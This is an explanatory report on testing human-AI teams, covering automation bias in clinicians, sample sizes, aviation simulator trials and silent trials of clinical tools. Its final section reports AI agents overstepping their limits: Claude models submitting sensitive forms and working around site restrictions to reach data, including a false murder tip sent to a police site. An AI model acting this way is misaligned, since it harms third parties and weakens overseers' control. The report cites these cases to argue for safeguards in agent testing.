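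When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that shows both patterns, with an AI that was 73% accurate at both tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. The tasks probably differed because people who know a subject well also know when to ignore advice about it.

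Those experiments mostly came before the spread of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), so an average person with AI would outscore roughly 70% of people without it. But they again did worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35).

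AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this update. People checked only 30 papers at each step, and a second AI agreed with 83% of the decisions to include or exclude a paper after full reading. Some errors are likely, though probably not enough to reverse such a consistent pattern. A bigger limitation is that only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Without that test, there is no way to tell whether people working with the AI did better than the AI would have done by itself.

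Trials with doctors fit the pattern. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to doctors' diagnostic reasoning in one randomised trial, although the model did well alone. In a second trial, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. In a third, from 2026, doctors improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. Neither of the later trials showed that doctors with AI outperformed the AI alone.

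The comparison that matters depends on the decision. The warning tool can't replace nurses, because it can't examine or treat anyone, so the main question is whether nurses do better with it than without it. For a task that an AI could do by itself, such as sorting routine scans, the hospital also needs to know how the AI scores alone. Collecting that score takes little extra work, since the researchers have already run the AI on the cases.

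### How people respond to wrong advice

An experiment can measure people's reliance on an AI with two rates. The adoption rate is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own was wrong and the AI's was right. The resistance rate is how often they keep their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%.

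Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

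The overall adoption and resistance rates were both about 64%, but they were less balanced when the decisions were split by whether the physician thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | Desirable response | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switch to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
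| Physician right, CORA wrong | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A cited passage on the right disease could make a wrong answer look well founded, even though citations are supposed to help people check answers. Physicians who accepted the wrong answer usually gave up a correct diagnosis. But only 48 of the 736 decisions tested whether physicians would resist a wrong answer, and the 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also didn't vary the quality of the citations, so they can't show that the citations caused the change. Physicians who already doubted themselves may have been less critical of the sources. Because everyone answered alone first, part of the overall gain may have come from considering the case a second time.

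The form of an explanation may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, but neither a diagnosis alone nor a ranked list of five possible diagnoses made a significant difference.

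The lists did the most harm when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists then followed its first choice 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% when they saw only a diagnosis and about 30% when they saw step-by-step reasoning. This is surprising, since a list of alternatives ought to encourage second thoughts. However, the groups received advice of different quality, which confounds the comparison. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step but put the right diagnosis first in only 65% of its lists. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

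In the medical trial by Jabbour and colleagues that *AI Consilium* describes, visual explanations didn't remove the harm from biased advice either. The first Vaccaro analysis found that explanations had no significant effect. The second found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations, but that comparison was exploratory and can't establish the cause. A design team therefore has no good reason to assume that its own explanations will protect users, and has to test them on cases where the AI's advice is wrong.

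Training doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT advice, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The second group scored 14 points lower out of 100, after adjustment. That difference is an average over all six cases, so if scores on the three cases without errors were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

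Warnings aimed at particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, which combined the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light can't help with an error that all three of the other models miss, though, because it then shows green beside a wrong diagnosis.

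Users' impressions are again a poor guide. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants who accepted more of an AI's biased advice tended to find it more helpful. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time with correct advice and 40% with incorrect advice, but their confidence didn't vary with the AI's accuracy.

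### Students, old cases and short sessions

Almost everyone in the nurse study was a student, and students may be easier to mislead. Morey, Rayo and Woods reply that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Other experiments partly contradict this. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, wrong AI feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students.

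Two studies of medical images group their readers by experience. In a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice from a simulated AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks. The table shows how often readers rated mammograms correctly with right and wrong advice, and how often they rated brain scans as normal without AI and when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm.

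| Readers | Mammograms: right advice → wrong advice | Brain scans: no AI → false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experience gave full protection in one study, though each figure there comes from only 30 readings, and much less protection in the other. The nurse study probably overstates how much misleading predictions would affect senior nurses, but it would be rash to assume they are immune. The study included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to settle the question.

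Another objection is that participants worked from the records of past patients. A nurse on a ward can look at the patient's colour, repeat a blood pressure reading or ask a colleague, and any of these might expose a bad prediction. But a ward nurse is also interrupted and has other patients, and may not check the patient at all if the screen shows a low risk. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger. The advantage of historical cases is that researchers know what happened next and can show participants a misleading prediction without endangering anyone.

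Ten cases also give people little time to learn where a tool goes wrong. With months of use and regular feedback, nurses might learn to distrust it for certain patients. But long use can also build misplaced trust. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct so that readers would trust the system, then gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the next 40 mammograms. Experiments with errors in half the cases may understate the danger, because frequent mistakes give people reason to become wary.

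The Ohio State researchers concede that joint testing is slow and expensive compared with automated tests of an algorithm, and that it requires considerable expertise. They are developing software to prepare test cases and a guide to simpler analyses, so that teams can test earlier, while changes are still affordable. Most of their laboratory's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants.

### A small experiment for a prototype

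A prototype experiment can be even smaller, because its purpose is to find large problems. It doesn't need a finished model either, because the designers can put prepared predictions into a mock-up of the screen. For the warning tool, they might choose 12 old cases, two of each kind in the table.

| What happened to the patient | Prediction on the screen | What the designers look for |
|---|---|---|
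| Deteriorated | High risk | Do nurses act sooner than without the tool? |
| Deteriorated | Medium risk | Do they look further or wait? |
| Deteriorated | Low risk | Do they still notice the danger? |
| Stayed stable | Low risk | Does the tool save them time? |
| Stayed stable | Medium risk | Do they order needless checks? |
| Stayed stable | High risk | How quickly do they dismiss the alarm? |

The misleading predictions should come from the model's real errors in component tests wherever possible, because errors that designers invent may be too easy or too hard to spot. Eight nurses then each judge all 12 cases, six with the tool and six without, in the two-group arrangement. They rate their concern and say what they would do next. Afterwards, the designers go through the misleading cases with them, explain the deception and ask each nurse what they looked at.

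Eight nurses and two missed emergencies give only 16 judgements, eight with the tool and eight without. If nurses recognise the danger in seven of the eight judgements without the tool but only two of the eight with it, the designers should change the screen and repeat the test with new cases. If the counts are six and five, the experiment provides very little evidence, and reporting that the tool is safe would be a mistake.

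*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a larger study of this kind. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant that listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors' three best guesses included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer.

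The assistant also ran during the unassisted consultations, hidden from the doctors, which is a method worth copying. In the consultations where the hidden AI was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. When doctors could see the AI's wrong suggestion, the figure was 55.8%. Without the hidden comparison, the designers might have blamed all of the 55.8% on over-reliance, when many of these cases were hard for everyone. The 17-point difference wasn't statistically significant (*P* = 0.09), so over-reliance remains a concern to examine further. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the authors' affiliations, and the unassisted doctors had none of their usual reference sources, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would in a clinic.

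Designers can prepare for such an experiment with a short expert review. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers a preliminary list of 14 rules of thumb, developed at Ohio State, for technology that has to work as part of a team. They cover matters such as noticing events, making sense of them and coordinating. The first rule is that a machine should show people how its picture of the world differs from reality, even when it can't detect the difference itself. The warning tool, for example, could display the age of each blood result beside the prediction. Rayo regards such rules as a first step and still expects a test with people afterwards.

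### Sample size and case mix for final validation

For final validation, the hospital needs licensed nurses with different amounts of experience, including some who work nights. The comparison group should have the charts and reference sources nurses normally use. There should be separate pass marks for when the AI's advice is right and when it is wrong, so that a gain on one can't hide a loss on the other.

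Suppose that nurses alone recognise 60% of the deteriorating patients whom the tool misses, and that the hospital wants to rule out a fall of more than 10 percentage points. If the tool truly makes no difference, the number of judgements the hospital needs in each condition, for an 80% chance of showing this with 95% confidence, is about

*n* = 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.1² ≈ 297

This assumes independent judgements, but ten judgements by one nurse tend to resemble each other. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the number needed is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, and rises to about 560. This would require 56 or 57 nurses, each judging ten missed patients with the tool and ten without it, plus other cases so that they can't guess the pattern. A random sample of cases would need far more decisions. In the CORA study, only one decision in 15 tested resistance to wrong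 advice, so at that rate even 300 such decisions would require about 4,600 in total.

More participants can't make up for too few cases. If every participant judges every case, the uncertainty in an average effect is roughly

standard error = √(*v*ₚ / *P* + *v*꜀ / *C* + *v*ₑ / (*P* × *C*))

where *P* is the number of participants, *C* is the number of cases, and the three *v* terms are the variances between participants, between cases, and from everything else. Suppose these are 900, 900 and 3,600, in squared percentage points. With 462 participants and 10 cases the standard error is 9.6 points, nearly all of it from the cases. With 50 participants and 50 cases it is 6.1 points, from about half as many judgements. The nurse study's large sample therefore supports conclusions about many nurses, but only about patients who resemble the ten it used.

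Finding enough cases can be the hardest part. If two patients are missed in every 1,000 admissions, collecting 60 missed cases would require the records of about 30,000 admissions. One hospital may need several years to collect that many, so sharing cases with other hospitals that use the same version of the tool may be quicker.

A set with plenty of emergencies also changes how people behave. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who searched images for a target missed fewer targets, and raised more false alarms, as targets became more common. Nurses who find half of their test patients in danger will probably be more alert than nurses on a ward where 2% are. Weighting the results by how often each kind of case occurs can't correct for the extra alertness, so the hospital needs a second set of cases with a realistic mix, in which a nurse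 may see only one emergency among 50 patients.

Few teams can measure everything. In *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI that supports clinical decisions, evaluators decide for each level what to measure and what to record as an assumption. For example, if the hospital tests only day-shift nurses, its validation plan should state the assumption that night staff respond to wrong predictions the same way.

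## Simulated operations with trained operators

In the nurse experiment, participants rated patients one at a time, and no rating affected what happened afterwards. On a ward, a nurse who spends ten minutes on a false alarm has ten minutes less for other patients. Human-in-the-loop simulations reproduce these knock-on effects because the situation in the simulated cockpit, control tower or ward changes in response to what the operators do.

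The Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), for example, changes the runway order unless the tower controller objects in time. In a case-by-case experiment, researchers could show a controller 50 proposed orders and count how many bad ones the controller rejects. In a simulation, the controller also has to talk to pilots, and the aircraft keep moving while the controller thinks. A controller who accepts a bad order has to deal with the result a minute later, perhaps by telling an aircraft to abandon its landing. Researchers can also stage a shift change halfway through a resequencing, or close the runway.

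Because the simulated traffic is realistic, a controller might meet only one or two serious AI errors in an hour, compared with dozens in an hour of separate cases. Simulation is therefore a poor way to estimate how often people accept wrong advice, though it is a good way to find out what happens after they do.

### Measuring workload, awareness and recovery

Researchers usually combine several measures, because an operator can achieve a good outcome and still be exhausted. For example, CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes simulations of a JARVIS assistant for pilots flying alone, in which researchers recorded the pilots' strategic decisions, studied workload and situation awareness, and asked about trust afterwards. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

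| Measure | How researchers take it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task outcome | The simulator logs results such as the smallest gap between two aircraft | A team can do well by luck |
| Workload | After each run, operators fill in a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, which covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and performance | One rating for a whole run can hide a short overload |
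| Situation awareness | Researchers freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens, ask about the situation and check the answers against the log | Freezing interrupts the work, and the questions hint at what matters |
| Time to notice an AI failure | A clock runs from the start of the fault to the operator's first remark or correction | An operator may notice and say nothing |
| Time to recover | The clock runs until the situation is safe again | Some operators never recover, so they have no time to average |

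Averaging recovery times over only the operators who recovered can badly distort a result. Suppose that ten controllers face a wrong runway order, eight correct it after an average of 12 seconds, and two never notice. The 12-second average leaves out the two controllers who matter most. A better approach is to take a time limit from the traffic, such as the 30 seconds before an aircraft must abandon its landing, and report that eight out of ten recovered in time.

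Researchers also have to time the whole decision. A flight crew can take 12 to 15 minutes to find a new airport, whereas HAIKU's diversion assistant calculates up to three options in under a minute, according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. But the crew still have to read the options, question them and agree on one. A fair comparison would time both methods from when the crew learn that the airport has closed until they choose another.

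SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), a guide from a European aviation project, advises evaluators to look for measures that respond only to the state they want to measure. Few measures do. Sweating, for instance, increases with both startle and effort, so a skin sensor alone can't distinguish a startled pilot from a busy one. The guide therefore recommends combining measures. It also advises varying the order of the test conditions so that practice or tiredness doesn't favour one of them.

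Evaluators should be wary of measures that come from the assistant itself. FOCUS, HAIKU's assistant for startled pilots, calculates a situation awareness score that falls when the pilot hasn't looked at an instrument for a while. It then highlights the instrument until the pilot looks. A higher score with FOCUS switched on would mainly show that the highlighting works, because a pilot can look at an instrument without taking in the reading.

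### FOCUS in the simulator

HAIKU had held a first round of validation for all six of its assistants by the end of February 2024, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. For FOCUS, Duchevet and colleagues describe a trial with five professional pilots, four qualified on the Airbus A320 and one on a Boeing. After about 20 minutes of practice, each pilot flew an A320 simulator alone. There were two scenarios:

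- Lightning strikes the aircraft on its final approach, with a bang and a flash, and the electrical damage disconnects the automatic systems.
- Cargo breaks loose shortly after take-off and shifts the aircraft's balance, so the nose pitches up sharply.

All five pilots flew the lightning scenario, but only three had time to fly the other. No group flew without FOCUS. The software for detecting startle didn't exist yet, so a researcher stood in for it, in what is known as a Wizard of Oz test. This let the team try the rest of the design early, but the trial provides no evidence about false alarms or missed startles.

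On a scale of 1 to 10, pilots rated the lightning strike 7.0 for startle and 7.6 for surprise, and the cargo shift 3.7 and 5.0. They gave the attention guidance 3.85 out of 5 for usefulness. One pilot had missed a change in speed until FOCUS highlighted it. But the pilots weren't sure that FOCUS reduced the harmful effects of startle, which is its main purpose.

The trial was more informative about what didn't work. To calm the pilot, a green light brightened and dimmed in a ten-second breathing rhythm, and a wristband vibrated like a heart beating 60 times a minute. Pilots had tried both during practice, but in the emergency they found it hard to think about their breathing, and none of them noticed the wristband. Nobody found the heart-rate display useful either. A walk-through of a mock-up would probably have missed these problems, because participants would have had attention to spare.

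The highlighting also caused problems. FOCUS drew a box around each neglected instrument, and the box turned into a red warning if the pilot still didn't look. As pilots fell behind, more boxes appeared, until some pilots no longer knew where to look first. The eye tracker repeatedly failed to detect glances at the heading and at the indicator for lining up with the runway, so those boxes stayed red however often the pilot looked.

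The spoken guidance that the team added before the second round can name one instrument at a time, which may show pilots where to look first. It can't compensate for a faulty eye tracker, though, so it might tell a pilot to check an instrument they have just read.

Speech can also create problems. In *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026) had four professional pilots try an assistant that carries out the checklist for an overheating engine. The pilots disliked its spoken commentary, mainly because it could mask other sounds and delay urgent tasks. FOCUS's voice therefore needed testing in a cockpit with all the usual alarms and radio calls.

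*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* gives only a qualitative summary of both rounds, which is that FOCUS helped startled pilots regain awareness and control quickly. The paper gives no recovery times, number of pilots or comparison for the second round, so it can't show how much FOCUS helped or whether the voice was an improvement.

For ISA, the paper reports controllers' opinions but no performance figures. Controllers expected to use ISA mainly when they were busy, partly because constant use might erode their skills. If controllers will switch ISA on during a rush, a later trial has to simulate that moment, when they have the least time to check its first suggestions.

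### Trials with a comparison

A trial of speech recognition for air traffic controllers used a stronger design. Twelve controllers from Austro Control, the Austrian air traffic service, each completed two runs with the software and two without it, in medium and heavy traffic. The time they spent clicking fell 97% with the software, from 12,800 seconds to 405, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, which manages European air traffic research. Because the same people worked under both conditions, differences between controllers can't explain the result. But click time doesn't account for unnoticed errors, since a controller who missed that the software had misheard an altitude would save just as many clicks.

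In 2025, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues compared two cockpit assistants in *A Pilot Study*. Their 23 volunteers, among whom private pilots were over-represented, flew a light aircraft in a home flight simulator. One assistant, LISA, monitored the flight data and issued short warnings based on past accidents. The other was a chatbot using Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model, with access to aircraft manuals and other flying material. It responded only when asked.

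In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed before take-off. The only sign was a reading of 2,500 rpm instead of at least 2,650. Pilots passed if they refused to take off. None of the pilots with the chatbot passed, compared with 80% of those with LISA. In the second scenario, the aircraft worked properly but was at a hot, high mountain airport where the wind favoured the more dangerous runway. With two attempts allowed, 36% of the chatbot group climbed to safety, compared with everyone in the LISA group.

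Arnold and colleagues attribute two of the crashes directly to the chatbot. A newer model would probably give better answers, but a pilot who hasn't noticed the low reading would still have no reason to ask about it. The experiment is therefore good evidence for warnings that appear without the pilot having to ask. It can't show that the chatbot was worse than no assistant, because no group flew without one.

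LISA compares each flight with accident reports, and its developers wrote scenarios that closely recreate real accidents. The LISA result is strong evidence that the system can help pilots avoid a familiar kind of accident, but much weaker evidence of how they would manage in an emergency unlike any in its records.

### Injecting failures

Researchers inject a failure by changing the simulation while operators are using it. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, a computer script raised the oil temperature in the left engine, either at a set time or on a researcher's command. When the simulated aircraft detected the fault, the script sounded the warning and displayed the checklist. The assistant then carried out the items one by one, with a countdown of 5 to 10 seconds during which the pilot could stop it. Because the script controls the fault, every pilot can face the same one at the same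 point in the flight.

That was a failure of the aircraft, and researchers also have to make the AI fail. With ISA they could do this in several ways:

- freeze the link to the screen, so that the controller sees an old order
- feed ISA a wrong speed for one aircraft, so that its own network works out a bad order
- replace ISA's output with a bad order prepared in advance
- switch ISA off during heavy traffic

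It is sensible to test with both false input and prepared output. False input leads to realistic mistakes, but ISA might still produce correct output. Prepared output guarantees an error at the right moment, but designers may choose one that is unusually easy to spot. The team should also record what the operators were doing when the fault began, since a controller who is talking to a pilot will probably take longer to notice it.

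The US National Academies' 2022 report, *Human-AI Teaming: State-of-the-Art and Research Needs*, calls for better ways to test human-AI teams at and beyond the limits of what the AI can do. Neural networks may fail on data that differ only slightly from their training data, and people may then unexpectedly have to take over new tasks. Tests that stay within the AI's limits therefore miss the moments when the team depends most on the person. Events that push a system past its limits are also rare and often arise from subtle interactions that nobody anticipated.

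Simulations can test how operators handle unforeseen events, even though nobody can write a scenario for an event they haven't thought of. The scenario only has to include something that neither the operators nor the AI has prepared for, so that researchers can see whether the operators notice it, share information and find another way to do the job. One method in the National Academies' report measures how the people and the machine interact before, during and after a disturbance. The committee considers such methods promising but wants more research on them.

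Hazard analysis is a good source of scenarios. For HAIKU's diversion assistant, dos Reis and colleagues planned to use STPA, which treats accidents as failures of control, to identify hazardous scenarios while having pilots try different divisions of work in exploratory simulations. They would then move a final version to a more realistic simulator. Someone outside the design team should also add scenarios, because designers tend to think of failures they have already dealt with.

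The team must choose the off-normal scenarios and pass criteria before anyone sees the results. Suppose an assistant makes no difference, so that each of ten scenarios is equally likely to come out for or against it. The chance that at least three come out in its favour is about 95%. A team that chose its scenarios afterwards could report only the favourable ones and honestly believe that the rest were unrealistic. If a scenario goes wrong, for instance because the simulator crashes, the team should report that it dropped the run and why.

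### Can the simulator be believed?

A simulation is weak evidence if the simulated aircraft don't behave like real ones. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin*. A digital twin is a computer model of a real system, able to take in new data from that system and make predictions. This one represents airspace over the UK and comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its main purpose is to train and test AI agents that control air traffic, but it could also become a training tool for human controllers.

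The argument is structured like a safety case, but its top claim is that the twin is accurate and faithful enough for its intended uses. The twin covers the airspace that London Area Control manages, between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, and the imaginary sectors in which NATS trains beginners. It includes only a simplified form of the busier airspace lower down, where aircraft leave and approach London's airports, so a result about handovers between the upper and lower airspace would need further support.

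Accuracy is how closely the twin matches recorded data, and fidelity is how realistically it represents the airspace. Keane and colleagues divide fidelity into completeness, resolution and plausibility. They add that both accuracy and fidelity depend on running the model without errors and handling uncertainty properly. The table lists claims a team could test, based on these definitions, with examples of suitable evidence.

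| Claim | Example of evidence |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: simulated flights match recorded ones | Errors in predicted position and height, on days the model didn't learn from, stay below a limit set beforehand |
| Completeness: the twin includes everything relevant | Working controllers check its list of routes, weather data and types of instruction |
| Resolution: each part is detailed enough | Results stay the same when the team uses more frequent position data |
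| Plausibility: nothing behaves impossibly | Automatic checks find no climbs or turns beyond an aircraft's limits |
| Uncertainty: predictions vary as real flights do | Of 1,000 real flights, about 900 stay within the range that the twin gives as 90% likely |
| Integrity: the data and software work without errors | Software tests pass, and samples of the data match the original records |

The standard each claim must meet depends on how the twin will be used. Its radar data arrive every six seconds, and an aircraft flying at 450 knots covers three-quarters of a nautical mile in that time. This interval hardly matters for planning how many controllers to employ next summer, but it matters more for testing how quickly a controller reacts when two aircraft come close, because controllers in this kind of airspace typically keep aircraft five nautical miles apart.

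The twin also has to reproduce the spread of real flights, because averages can hide poor fidelity. If the simulated aircraft climbed at the right rate on average but all climbed at nearly the same rate, controllers would never meet the heavy aircraft that climbs unusually slowly into another's path. An assistant could then pass every run without facing that problem.

Keane and colleagues don't yet say that the twin meets its top claim. Their framework sets out the evidence the team must produce and the thresholds it must meet. They deliberately leave safety out because the twin is currently for research and training.

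Researchers also need evidence that operators behave in the simulator as they do at work, which even a perfect model of air traffic wouldn't provide. The FOCUS trial included some evidence of this, since the pilots' ratings, faces and body sensors all indicated that the lightning strike had startled or surprised them. The cargo shift startled them much less, so it was a weaker test of an assistant meant to help startled pilots. The A320 cockpit is also laid out for two pilots, which may have made flying alone harder than in an aircraft designed for one.

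### Few experts, short sessions

Licensed pilots and controllers are scarce and expensive, so most of these trials are small. They are still good at finding common faults. If a fault would trouble 30% of pilots, a trial with five of them has an 83% chance of revealing it. If it would trouble only 10%, the chance falls to 41%.

They are much worse at showing that a design is safe. If all five pilots recover from an emergency, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that more than about 55% of such pilots would recover. Repeating the emergency ten times with each pilot doesn't help much, because after the first time they know what is coming, so the number of people matters more than the number of runs when testing responses to surprises. Larger trials are possible. EASA's test of a training technique for startle included 40 pilots.

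Short sessions also tend to miss problems that develop slowly. After only 20 minutes with an assistant, pilots may make it look worse than it is by using it clumsily, or safer than it is by watching it more closely than they would after a year of good advice. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* suggests simulations that last months, so that researchers can see how habits and complacency develop. Few employers would release controllers for that long. A less demanding start would be to bring the same people back for several sessions, with the AI making its first serious error in the last one.

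### When a simulation counts towards final validation

A simulation study can be called "validation" without being a decision to put a system into service. CODA, a European project on automation that adapts to a controller's predicted mental state, announced "final validation results" for its progress from TRL 1 to TRL 2, when the design was still a concept. The SESAR Joint Undertaking published a TRL 6 assessment of software that directs controllers' attention to the relevant parts of the screen. The assessment ended with a conclusion about moving to the next phase of development. Both are reasonable uses of simulation.

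Like any other final test, a simulation used for final validation needs a finished design, typical users and pass marks set beforehand. It also has to meet three conditions of its own:

- Someone independent chose or checked the scenarios.
- Operators also work without the AI, or with the present system, in comparable scenarios.
- There is evidence that the simulator is realistic enough for the claim in question.

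The first FOCUS trial met few of these conditions, but it did not need to, because it was meant to improve a prototype. A final trial would also need more pilots. To support the claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of pilots recover in time, 29 pilots would have to face the emergency for the first time and all recover in time. If the team allowed one failure, it would need 46 pilots.

A simulation may be the best evidence available before release for emergencies, since no airline would stage a lightning strike with passengers on board. The same applies to the hospital's warning tool. In a simulated night shift, with actors or mannequins as patients, the researchers could cut the tool's data link during the handover and time how long the nurses take to notice and return to their old rounds.

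## Trials in real use and monitoring after release

Using an AI tool on a real ward differs from testing it in a simulated night shift, where nurses know that their patient is a mannequin. On a real ward, researchers haven't selected the patients, blood results arrive late, and staff haven't volunteered for a study. A faulty tool can also hurt people there, so a careful hospital introduces it in steps and decides beforehand what would prevent the next step.

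*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out six stages for AI that helps doctors choose heart-rhythm drugs, and the last four happen in real use. The table applies those four to the hospital's hypothetical warning tool.

| Step | What the hospital measures | Who bears the risk | What stops the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Timely alarms, false alarms, missing or late data | Nobody is treated differently, but patients' data need protection | The tool misses its targets on live data |
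| Small supervised release | How nurses use the alarms, what goes wrong, how much work it adds | Patients on one ward | A serious error without a quick remedy, or nurses who ignore the alarms |
| Comparative trial | Patients' outcomes with the tool and without it | Patients with the tool if it does harm, and patients without it if it helps | An interim check that shows harm |
| Full release | The same figures month by month, and any change in patients, equipment or habits | Every adult on a general ward | A figure crosses a limit set in advance |

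### Silent trials

In a silent trial, researchers compare the tool's hidden predictions on live data with what happens to the patients. They also learn things that archived data can't show, such as how often a blood result is missing when the tool needs it. The developers leave the model unchanged throughout.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether a blockage is causing an infant's swollen kidney. Its developers measured it by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the model's AUC was between 0.85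 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

No infant received worse care because of the failure. If the hospital had gone straight to live use, the model would have given doctors advice no better than chance, despite its excellent laboratory score.

The length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, where a model predicted how long each child would stay. Every stay has a length, so all 1,052 admissions tested the model. Deterioration is much rarer, so the warning tool needed about 7,000 admissions to show that it meets its 85% target. That would take seven months at 1,000 a month, although a broken data feed would show up in the first week.

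A silent trial also shows how well nurses do without the tool. Suppose the tool flags 18 deteriorating patients in a month, but nurses had already called a doctor for 14 of them before the hidden alarm. The alarm would have given nurses new information in only four cases, so the tool is much less valuable than its 90% detection rate suggests. But a silent trial can't show how nurses will respond to alarms they can see.

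The team should also decide beforehand whether anyone will look at the hidden alarms as they arise, because a researcher who sees one for an untreated patient can hardly keep quiet.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found that researchers use the term "silent trial" in quite different ways and have no formal guidance to follow. A hospital that hears of a successful silent trial should therefore ask how long it lasted, whether the model changed during it, and whether staff could see any of the output.

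Hiding a system's output protects people only if the system can't act by itself, and AI agents often can. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), four kinds of unintended action that its Claude models had taken on real websites, including submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions to reach data. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, describes a case from July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them nearly twelve weeks later. Anthropic considers the impact of all these cases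 minimal, but it has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Tests of agents therefore need their own safeguards, such as copies of websites instead of live ones, a block on outgoing forms, and someone who reads the logs promptly.

### The first live users

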